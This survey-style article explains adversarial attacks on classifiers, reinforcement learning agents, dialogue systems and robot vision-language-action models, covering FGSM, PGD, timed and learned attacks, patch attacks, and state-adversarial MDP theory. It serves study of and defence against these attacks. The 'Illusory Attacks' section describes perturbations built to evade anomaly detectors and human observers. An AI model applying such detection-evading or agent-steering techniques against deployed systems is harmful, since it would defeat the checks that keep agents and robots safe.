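# Adversarial robustness of reinforcement learning agents and dialogue systems

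## Adversarial examples in classifiers, and what changes when a model acts or talks

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep working when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers first studied it in classifiers, which take one fixed input, such as a photograph, and return one label, such as "cat". An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) instead makes a long series of decisions, for example to steer a car or play a video game, and a dialogue system writes a reply, gets an answer and writes another. These models are also mostly neural networks, and altered inputs can make them fail too. The main remedy for classifiers is to train them on the attacks. It is less clear whether this works for agents and dialogue systems, because it relies on features of classification that acting and talking lack.

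### Making an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, within a stated limit, so that a trained model fails on it. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* is not an interesting attack because the right answer changes too. Researchers therefore first define a perturbation set, the alterations an attacker may make. For images, the usual set lets the attacker change every pixel by at most a small amount ε (a bound on the "maximum norm" of the change). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255 of the brightness range. This bound is a rough stand-in for "a person would still see the same thing", so a model that withstands these changes may still fail on other harmless ones.

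The cheapest recipe for finding such an input comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network already involves a loss J, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and its gradient with respect to the weights θ. The same calculation yields the gradient with respect to the input x, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would make the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full ε in the worse direction:

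x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each entry.

Suppose a linear classifier with three features computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) scores 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the classifier answers "yes", which we assume is correct. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.1. The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers the two features with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.3). The new score is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1, and the answer flips to "no". Each change was small, but all three lowered the score, by a total of 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. Random changes of the same size would seldom flip the answer, because only one of the eight ways to move three features up or down by 0.1 does so.

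Classifiers with more features are easier to attack. With n features and an average weight of size m, the score shifts by εmn. If the average weight is still 2, as above, but the classifier has 1,000 features, changing each by 0.0003 produces the same shift of 0.6. Images have thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Their attack, FGSM, made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% (using ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the central assumption of their explanation, that an image and its FGSM version fall within one region where the network is exactly linear,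 and found that they do not. The network bent more along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

FGSM needs the gradient, so the attacker must have the weights of the victim (the model under attack). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) calls this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Black-box attacks can still work because an adversarial example made against one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training data. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the victim.

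### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made against it. Goodfellow and colleagues took half the training loss from ordinary images and half from FGSM versions of them, recomputed at every step against the current weights. Error on FGSM attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit came from choosing the worst direction rather than from perturbing the images in general.

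FGSM takes a single step, though, and a network that resists one step may give way to several. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal without reference to any particular attack, as a minimisation over a maximisation:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the alteration δ, from the set S of permitted perturbations, that most increases the loss L on one example. E averages this worst-case loss over the data, and in the outer minimisation the trainer adjusts the weights to reduce that average. If the worst-case loss is small for an input, no alteration in S can fool the model on it, whatever method the attacker uses.

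Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM-like steps and pulls the input back inside the permitted set after each one. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods would not find much worse inputs, though it can't rule out worse inputs that those methods miss. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

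Researchers have continued to work on that objective. The RobustBench leaderboard, from which *VanillaBench* (2026) draws its data, lists 98 networks for the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 alone and scores them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Adversarial training slightly reduced Goodfellow and colleagues' error on unaltered digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, but it usually increases error on harder images, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still treats some loss of ordinary accuracy as a common side effect. Rando and colleagues regard even this "toy" problem, with its fixed limit and clear labels, as largely unsolved, so the defences that agents and dialogue systems borrow from it are only partial.

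### From pixels to words

Text was the first hard case because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be altered slightly. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead perturbed the word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. They took one gradient step of fixed length in the direction that made the correct label less likely. They also had to rescale the embeddings to a standard size, because otherwise the network could have made them so large that the perturbation no longer mattered. On IMDB film reviews, which the model classifies as positive or negative, the error rate fell from 7.39% to 6.21%, while random perturbations of the labelled reviews only lowered it to 7.20%. A variant called virtual adversarial training lowered it to 5.91%. This variant penalises the model when a perturbation changes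 the model's output, whether or not that output was correct, so it can also use unlabelled reviews.

Miyato and colleagues' method was a way to make a classifier more accurate, and they said it was not a defence. A perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any actual word, and an attacker who types text can't reach the embedding layer.

An attacker who does type text can edit words or add them. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added sentences to Wikipedia paragraphs from which models picked out phrases to answer questions. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the model correctly picked John Elway. When Jia and Liang appended a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model's answer changed to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models,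 such sentences cut the average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) from 75% to 36%. With one added sentence chosen at random, people's score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%.

Jia and Liang distinguished over-sensitive models from over-stable ones, and the distinction also applies to conversation. An image classifier under FGSM is over-sensitive because its answer changes even though the meaning of the image has not. The question-answering models they tested were over-stable because they treated a sentence about another player in another game as if it answered the question.

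Retraining on these attacks raised one model's score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the extra sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and drew on a different set of false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to discount last sentences and a few familiar names. This was partly because running the full attack on every training paragraph was too expensive, so they generated the sentences once, by rule, and skipped the inner maximisation, the search for whatever hurt the current model most. Later attacks, which *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) surveys, swap characters, words or tokens, and some use gradients to propose the replacement. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports that faster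 attacks of this kind have made proper adversarial training on text more practical, and that large language models remain susceptible when people use them as text classifiers.

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) use "adversarial training" in a different sense. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell human replies from generated ones, and reward the dialogue model when its replies pass for human. The method aims to produce natural-sounding text rather than resistance to attack, and it does not involve altering inputs to cause failures.

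### Models that act and models that talk

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a car at a crossing, the states could be "red light", "green light" and "across", and the actions "wait" and "go". Waiting on red gives a reward of −1, and half the time the light then turns green. Going gives a reward of 10 on green and −100 on red, and ends the episode in both cases. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not, for example, on how long the car has already waited.

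A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action. Here, a sensible policy is "wait on red, go on green". In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The network often cannot access the state directly and works from an observation of it, such as a camera image. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* that this observation may not match the true state.

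The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a car that waits twice and then goes gets a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. From a red light, the sensible policy's expected return is about 6.4, averaged over short and long waits.

An end-to-end dialogue system is a single trained model that maps the conversation so far to the next reply. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, contrast it with the older design, a chain of separate modules that interpret the message, track the state of the conversation, choose a response and put it into words. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained an early end-to-end system on helpdesk chats and another on film subtitles.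 When a user reported trouble with a VPN connection, the helpdesk model responded with a question about the user's operating system. The subtitle model was over-sensitive to paraphrase even without an attacker. It answered that it was a lawyer when asked for its job, but a doctor when asked what it did.

### Where the analogy breaks

FGSM's formula requires the correct label, y, but the frames of a video game aren't labeled with the correct joystick move. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied FGSM to game-playing agents by using the policy's own preferred action as the label, which assumes that the policy plays well. Virtual adversarial training had made a similar substitution. Unlike a misclassified image, which is a failure by definition, a changed action may be just as good as the one it replaced, so any damage has to be measured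 by the drop in the agent's return.

When a model acts or talks, one mistake can also lead to others. Supervised learning commonly assumes that examples come independently from one fixed distribution, so an error on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed that sequential decisions break this assumption, because what the model sees later depends on what it did earlier. In Pong, altering one frame at the wrong moment can lose the point, while the same alteration as the ball flies away may do no harm. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, add that a corrupted observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision. Dialogue is also sequential, since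 each reply becomes part of the next input. The objective of Mądry and colleagues averages over separate examples, so it doesn't account for how one decision affects later inputs.

The training data also differ. A classifier learns from a fixed set, which the trainer can attack image by image, whereas an agent gathers its examples as it acts. Huang and colleagues note that the training algorithm and even the random initial weights affect which states the agent encounters. Attacks during training therefore make the present decision harder and also change what the agent learns from. An agent that keeps failing early in an episode may see very little of what comes after.

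An attacker makes one alteration to a classifier's input, but can interact repeatedly with an agent or a dialogue system. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Policies* that an attacker usually can't edit another agent's observations but may well be able to act in the same environment. They trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots that reliably beat strong victims through their behaviour alone. Further training protected a victim against one such opponent, but the same method then produced another that beat it. Similarly, a person talking to a dialogue system can read a reply, reword the request and try again. Neither case has an original input from which to measure ε.

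Finally, many outputs can be acceptable. *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018) notes that in ordinary evaluation one message can have several correct replies, so there is no single right answer against which to measure accuracy. The same problem arises when judging whether an attack has succeeded. When Henderson and colleagues dropped one letter from a remark that the film *Inside Out* is really funny, the model's reply went from calling the film hilarious to not finding it very funny. A person might have given either reply, so the change alone does not show that the model failed.

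## Attacks on what an agent observes

Attacks that alter an agent's observations but leave the environment alone are the ones that most resemble attacks on classifiers. In Pong, for example, the ball stays where it is, but the paddle moves as if the ball were somewhere else. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) distinguish these attacks from those that change the agent's actions before they reach the motors and those that change the environment itself, such as the surface of a road. Attacks on observations came first because methods for attacking classifiers carry over almost unchanged, including the perturbation set that limits each pixel's change to ε.

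### FGSM without a label

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They ran FGSM on every frame before the agent saw it. Frames have no correct label, so they used the policy's preferred action as the label. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives that action.

This works directly for two of the three training algorithms they tested, TRPO and A3C, because both train a network that outputs action probabilities. The third, DQN (deep Q-network), trains a network that outputs Q-values. An action's Q-value is the return expected from taking it now and playing as well as possible afterwards, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. FGSM therefore has no gradient to follow, because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes which action that is.

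Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 for "up", "stay" and "down" become probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. If brightening one pixel lowers the first Q-value to 1.99, the agent still goes up, but the probability of "up" falls slightly, so the attacker knows to brighten that pixel. The softmax is used only to compute the attack, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

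For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes. In many cases, an ε of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps, and 0.001 is about a quarter of one step, so saving the altered frame as such a file would erase the attack. An attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software, after the camera or game had produced them. The result at this size is therefore better evidence that the networks are fragile than that someone could attack them through a camera.

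"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" also tests attacks that limit the total change to the input but allow all of it to fall on a few pixels. The policy's input is the last four frames at 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so an average change of ε = 0.001 can turn about 28 of them from black to white. In Pong, the most effective change within this limit was to draw a fake ball below the real one. For the same ε, these attacks reduced the agent's performance the most, although a person could see the changes.

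All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. The attacks also worked without access to the victim's weights. Huang and colleagues made perturbations against one policy and applied them to another, trained either with the same algorithm from different starting weights or with a different algorithm. The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less, but in most games even perturbations from a different algorithm lowered the return significantly. The few-pixel attacks lost almost none of their effect when transferred. Whether or not the attacker knew the victim's algorithm, they still needed access to the game to train a substitute policy.

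### Choosing the moment

Huang and colleagues altered every frame and computed each perturbation independently. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) examined how many frames an attacker needs to alter, using a Pong agent trained with A3C and an ε of 0.001. Altering only every tenth frame had little effect. Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it for the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Successive frames of Pong look similar, so a perturbation that works on one tends to work on the next few. Xiao and colleagues later used the same property to attack in real time, because more careful optimisation of a perturbation is too slow to run on every frame.

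A3C also trains a value function, a network that estimates the expected return from the current frame onward. In Pong, this estimate rises when the agent is about to win a point. Kos and Song altered a frame only when the estimate was above 1.4. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode and was far more effective than the attack on every tenth frame, which altered 125.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, posed the choice as an optimisation problem. In an episode of L steps, the attacker can alter or spare each frame, which makes 2^L possible schedules, too many to search. They used a rule of thumb instead. At each frame, it subtracts the probability of the policy's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one:

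c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s)

The attacker acts when c is at or above a threshold, using a perturbation meant to make the agent choose its least preferred action. In one Pong episode, c was low at frame 25, where an attack had no effect, and high at frame 84, where an attack changed "up" to "down" and the agent lost the point. Across five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the steps this way did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

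Lin and colleagues' second tactic steers the agent to a state the attacker chooses. They trained a network to predict future frames from a series of actions, sampled 2,000 action sequences, and repeatedly narrowed them down to those whose predicted outcome came closest to the target. The attacker then perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. In three of the five games, the attack reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the frame predictions were less accurate.

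### The attacker's own learning problem

Confidence is only a stand-in for what a mistake would cost. Suppose a delivery robot has 20 steps to walk along a corridor of eight cells and pass a junction. Each step costs 1. In the corridor the robot can go on or wait. At the junction it can go straight on, to a goal worth 20, or turn right into a stairwell, which costs 20, and either one ends the episode. Its policy is always to go on and then straight on, and the attacker can flip any of these choices by altering an observation. Without discounting, the returns are:

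| Choices the attacker flips | Number of flips | Robot's return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 |
| Eleven in the corridor | 11 | 0 |
| Every one | 20 | −20 |
| Only the one at the junction | 1 | −29 |
| Eleven in the corridor, then the one at the junction | 12 | −40 |

An attacker can flip the robot's choice at most eleven times in the corridor and still let it arrive in time, which lowers its total reward by 11. A single flip at the junction lowers it by 40. An attack on every frame aims to flip every choice, but this does less harm than the single flip at the junction because it keeps the robot waiting in the corridor, away from the stairs.

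Lin and colleagues' rule can find the junction. If we turn Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, as they did for DQN, c is about 0.46 in the corridor, where waiting lowers the return by 1, and almost exactly 1 at the junction. But no threshold produces the attack in the last row of the table, because a threshold low enough to delay the robot in the corridor keeps it there until time runs out. The best attacker must plan ahead to stall the robot for eleven steps, leave it alone for eight and then strike. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call attackers that only try to spoil the current step "myopic" and show that they can therefore miss the worst attack.

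Planning over many steps for the highest total reward is what reinforcement learning does, so an attacker can use it too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, start from the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), an MDP in which an adversary alters what the agent observes but not the true state. If the victim's policy π is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. What remains is an ordinary MDP in which the attacker is the agent. Its state is the true state s, its action is the false observation ŝ that it shows the victim, and its reward is −r whenever the victim receives r. The next state s′ follows with probability

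p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

The victim picks its action from the false observation, but the environment transitions from the true state. The attacker incurs a large penalty for any observation outside the perturbation set, so its optimal policy in this MDP never uses one. That policy is the strongest possible attack on this victim.

Zhang and colleagues first solved such a problem exactly, in a small grid with a goal and several traps. The victim's policy was a table with no neural network, and the attacker could only report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. This was enough to send the victim into a trap repeatedly. The weakness lay in the policy, not in how a network processes images, so using a network that resists FGSM would not remove it.

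For larger problems, the attacker's policy is itself a neural network, a learned adversary. Zhang and colleagues trained one against each of four simulated walking and running robots, whose observations are lists of positions and speeds. The adversary outputs a change to the observation, and the program clips it to the permitted size. It never needs the victim's weights or gradients, only the chance to play against it many times. The return of a four-legged robot called Ant fell from 5,687 to −872, whereas random noise of the same size left it at 5,261 and the strongest earlier attack at 268. Under that earlier attack the robot more or less stopped. Under the learned one it moved in the wrong direction. (Zhang and colleagues also train victims and adversaries in alternation, as a defence.)

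When the observation is an image, this adversary has to choose thousands of pixel values at every step and learn by trial and error which of them matter. Sun and colleagues divide the task between a "director" and an "actor". The director, trained by reinforcement learning, observes the true state and chooses the action that the victim should take. The actor, which requires no training, then searches the perturbation set for the observation that most favours this action, using the victim's gradients much as an attack on a classifier would. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions. Where actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it chooses a target action and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as possible. For victims that sample their actions from a probability distribution, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the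 probabilities.

Sun and colleagues prove that splitting the job loses nothing, in that the best director, together with an actor that solves its search exactly, is a worst possible attack. In practice both are approximations. They compared the two forms with equal limits on the perturbation, against agents that had no defence:

| Task | Observation | Return without attack | Adversary outputs the perturbed state | Adversary names a target action |
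|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 3,167 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 numbers | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 numbers | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Boxing | image | 96 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | image | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | image | 46,278 | 43,615 | 0 |

The two forms are fairly close in strength when observations are short lists of numbers, and the first even does better on HalfCheetah. When observations are images, the first form barely hurts the victim. In Pong, at an ε of 0.0002, the agent still won 20 points to none, or nearly so, under the first form but lost every point under the second. An evaluation that relied on the first form would therefore have rated the agent as safe. The first form might have found stronger attacks with more training, since both had the same number of training steps and it had not converged.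 The second form requires access to the victim's weights, which a developer testing an agent has but an outsider usually lacks.

### Traces across a sequence

All these attacks limit the change at each step but not across the sequence as a whole. A change too small to notice in one observation may be obvious over several, because a real pole would not jump slightly left, right and left again. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector that had learned what normal sequences look like in four simulated robot and balancing tasks. With a false alarm rate of 3%, the detector caught earlier attacks, including the learned adversaries of Zhang and colleagues, almost every time.

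They then built attacks to evade such a detector. Their attacker lowers the victim's return while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, within a bound. The two distributions are over the whole sequences of observations and actions that the victim experiences with and without the attack. If the divergence is zero, no statistical test can do better than guessing at detecting the attack.

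Their one-step example shows how an attack can do harm without being detectable. An episode starts in state A a third of the time and in state B otherwise, and the victim must choose an action that suits the state. An unrestricted attacker always reports the wrong state, which cuts the expected return from 1 to 0, but the victim now sees A two thirds of the time and can notice the change. The undetectable attacker always reports B when the state is A, and reports A in only half of the B cases. Out of six typical episodes, two start in A and four in B, and the victim still sees two As and four Bs, although four of the six reports are false. Its expected return is 1/6. Staying undetectable slightly reduces the damage, and the attack requires some randomness in the environment.

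In the larger tasks, the older attacks did more damage than the hidden ones when detection was ignored. When Franzmeyer and colleagues counted every detected attack as a failure, the older attacks scored close to zero and the hidden ones did better. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks readily identified the older attacks, but called the hidden ones suspicious about as often as they did normal runs. With only ten participants, this is weak evidence that people can't tell hidden attacks from normal runs. The attacker must also know how the environment behaves and keep track of everything the victim has seen and done.

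### World models and robots

Recent agents often carry a memory from one step to the next, which gives a false observation another way to affect later steps. Agents of the Dreamer family learn a world model, a network that compresses each image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change, so that the agent can practise on predicted sequences. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four such agents on 20 simulated control tasks. With full access to the weights, they compared five objectives for gradient-based attacks: pushing the action probabilities away from their normal values, making the choice of action more random, lowering the agent's estimate of its future reward, shifting the internal state, and increasing the mismatch between the model's predictions and its observations.

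Lowering the value estimate did the most damage in 32 of the 80 pairings of agent and task, and making actions more random did the most in 28. The two attacks on the world model itself did the most damage in only four pairings each. Agents with world models are therefore vulnerable, but mostly through parts that many agents without a world model also have. Some perturbations made for one agent also worked on others, as Huang and colleagues had found for Atari policies.

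The timing of the attack also mattered. On four of the tasks, Zhang, Tan and colleagues scored the agents' performance across a range of perturbation sizes, with 1 as the maximum. Under the attack on the model's predictions, the original Dreamer agent scored 0.59 when they altered every frame, 0.75 when they altered only the first half of the episode, and 0.80 when they altered only the second half. It scored 0.80 when they altered every second frame and 0.95 when they altered every fourth, close to the 0.97 for random noise on every fourth frame. Lin and colleagues also attacked a quarter of the frames, but they chose which ones, and did as much harm as when they attacked every frame. The agents and games differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that tests with a fixed schedule underestimate the harm an attacker can do by altering few frames.

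Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the greater harm of early attacks to the agent's memory, which carries the error forward. The environment also carries errors forward, since a robot arm that has knocked over a cup faces a harder task even if its memory contains no errors.

Tests on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, separate the two more clearly. Most of these models learn from recorded demonstrations rather than reward, but they act in the same kind of loop as reinforcement learning agents. Attacks on them usually rely on a patch, a small area of the image that the attacker may change completely, leaving the rest untouched. A patch can be printed on paper, unlike a change of a thousandth in every pixel. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a natural-looking patch that made OpenVLA, an openly available model, fail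 every run on all four parts of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The model failed 23.5% of runs without a patch and 39.5% with an unoptimised patch. A printed version also worked on a real arm, which froze when the patch came into view and resumed when it was gone.

The attacker in that experiment had the model's weights. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) limits the attacker to designing the patch from the first frames of an episode. With ten frames, the patch made about 58% of runs fail, and many of the successful runs took longer, which a count of failures would miss.

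In the printed-patch test, the arm recovered as soon as the patch was gone, perhaps because it had stood still and disturbed nothing. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured recovery after attacks that make the arm move. They used a patch to attack a later version of OpenVLA, saved the exact state of the simulation at set moments, and restarted from each saved state without the patch and with the same number of steps left. After two seconds of attack, the robot completed 36.2% of a set of long tasks, all of which it completed from the same point without an attack.

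Any two seconds of bad movements might have made as many episodes unrecoverable, so Wu and colleagues ran controls. In one, they added errors to the robot's movements that were as large as those the patch had caused, but in random directions, and 89.9% of episodes remained recoverable. When the errors kept to one direction throughout, 87.0% did. With a patch of random content, 95.7% did. The optimised patch therefore has an effect that blocked vision and error size don't explain. It leads the robot into situations from which its policy can't recover, as the attacker at the junction does.

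Spotting and removing the patch therefore helps only if done early. Wu and colleagues also trained an add-on to help the model act correctly with the patch still in view. The add-on raised success on the long tasks from 7.7% to 47.4% when it was switched on about 0.4 seconds after the patch began to take effect. Much of that gain disappeared with longer delays.

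## Why a best policy may not exist when observations are corrupted

False observations can defeat an agent even when it has no neural network to fool, as in the grid with traps that Zhang and colleagues solved exactly. Such an agent needs a better policy, but a best one may not exist. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some policy always does at least as well as every other from every starting state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, showed that this guarantee can fail when an adversary alters what the agent observes.

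### The state-adversarial MDP

The state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) adds to an ordinary MDP an adversary ν and, for each state s, a set B(s) of states that the adversary may report in place of s. At each step the agent receives a report ŝ = ν(s) from B(s) and draws its action from π(a | ŝ). The reward and the next state depend on that action and on the true state s. For example, a car whose satellite positioning is off by two metres steers as if it were in the middle of its lane, but whether it hits a wall depends on where it actually is.

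In a robust MDP, an older model, the agent sees the true state and the adversary picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. This suits a robot that may have to carry a heavier load or cross a more slippery floor than it did in training. Because the agent sees the true state, it can choose an action for each state separately. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that robust value iteration then converges to the optimal policy in problems small enough to write out as a table. In an SA-MDP, the agent can only choose an action for each report, and the same report may stand for several true states that need different actions.

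A partially observable MDP (POMDP) also gives the agent imperfect observations, but fixed probabilities govern the errors. For example, a position sensor might read two metres too far left half the time and two metres too far right the other half, and an agent can average these errors out. An adversary instead makes the sensor err in whichever direction is worst for the agent's policy at its current position, so the errors change when the policy does. If the adversary's behaviour is fixed, however, the agent's problem becomes a POMDP, as Zhang and colleagues prove in their later paper on learned adversaries.

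### The worst case for one policy

If the agent's policy is fixed instead, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, and we can compute how badly the policy does against the strongest adversary. Write Ṽ(s) for the policy's expected return from state s under that adversary. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

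For each report the adversary could make in state s, the right-hand side averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the adversary chooses the report with the lowest average. Since Ṽ appears on both sides, the usual method is to start from any guess, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the results as the next guess, and repeat.

This converges because each sweep shrinks errors. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state. For any report, the rewards and probabilities are the same under both guesses, and only the last term differs, by at most 10γ. If every entry in one list is within 10γ of its counterpart in another, the lowest entries are also within 10γ of each other. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest gap by at most γ. Since a sweep leaves the true values unchanged, it brings any guess closer to them. With γ = 0.99, the error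 at least halves every 69 sweeps.

The calculation evaluates a given policy but doesn't show how to improve it. In an ordinary MDP, we could improve the policy one state at a time. Here, changing the action for one report also changes what the agent does in every other state that the adversary can disguise with that report.

### Three states and no best policy

Zhang and colleagues show the consequences in a world with three states, S1, S2 and S3, where the agent can stay or move. Moving takes it from S1 to S2, S2 to S3, and S3 back to S1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving in S1 or staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's appendix prints some transitions inconsistently, but these rules reproduce its values.) The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may report any state as any other.

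Without an adversary, the best policy is to move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3, which has a value of 100 from every state. An adversary that reports S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when the agent is anywhere else, makes this policy choose the wrong action in every state. If the sweeps start from a guess of 100 for each state, the estimates fall to 99, then 98.01, and so on toward 0.

Of the eight deterministic memoryless policies, six stay on some reports and move on others, and the adversary can reduce the return of all six to 0 in the same way. The other two ignore the report. The table gives worst-case returns for these policies and for two that choose at random. The last row is a case that Zhang and colleagues don't list, calculated under the same rules.

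| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move if the report is S1, otherwise stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move with probability 1/2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 1/10 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

In an ordinary MDP, an agent never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one. Here, no deterministic policy does as well as tossing a coin from all three states. Always staying is worse from S1, and the other seven deterministic policies are worse from every state. Tossing a coin gives the agent some chance of acting correctly in each state without relying on an observation that may be false.

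No memoryless policy, random or not, is best from every state. Always staying earns 100 from S2 and S3, which is the maximum, so a best policy would also have to earn 100 from both. The adversary can make any report in those two states, so the policy would have to stay with certainty on every report. But then it would earn nothing from S1, where the coin toss earns 50. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that a best policy can also fail to exist when several agents act together.

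### How much an attack can cost

Even without a best policy, it is possible to limit what a given policy loses. Zhang and colleagues measure how far a false report can shift the agent's action probabilities, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. If a false report turns a 0.9 chance of braking and a 0.1 chance of accelerating into 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. Let D be the largest such shift over all states and permitted reports, and R the size of the largest reward. If V(s) is the policy's value without an attack, then

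V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

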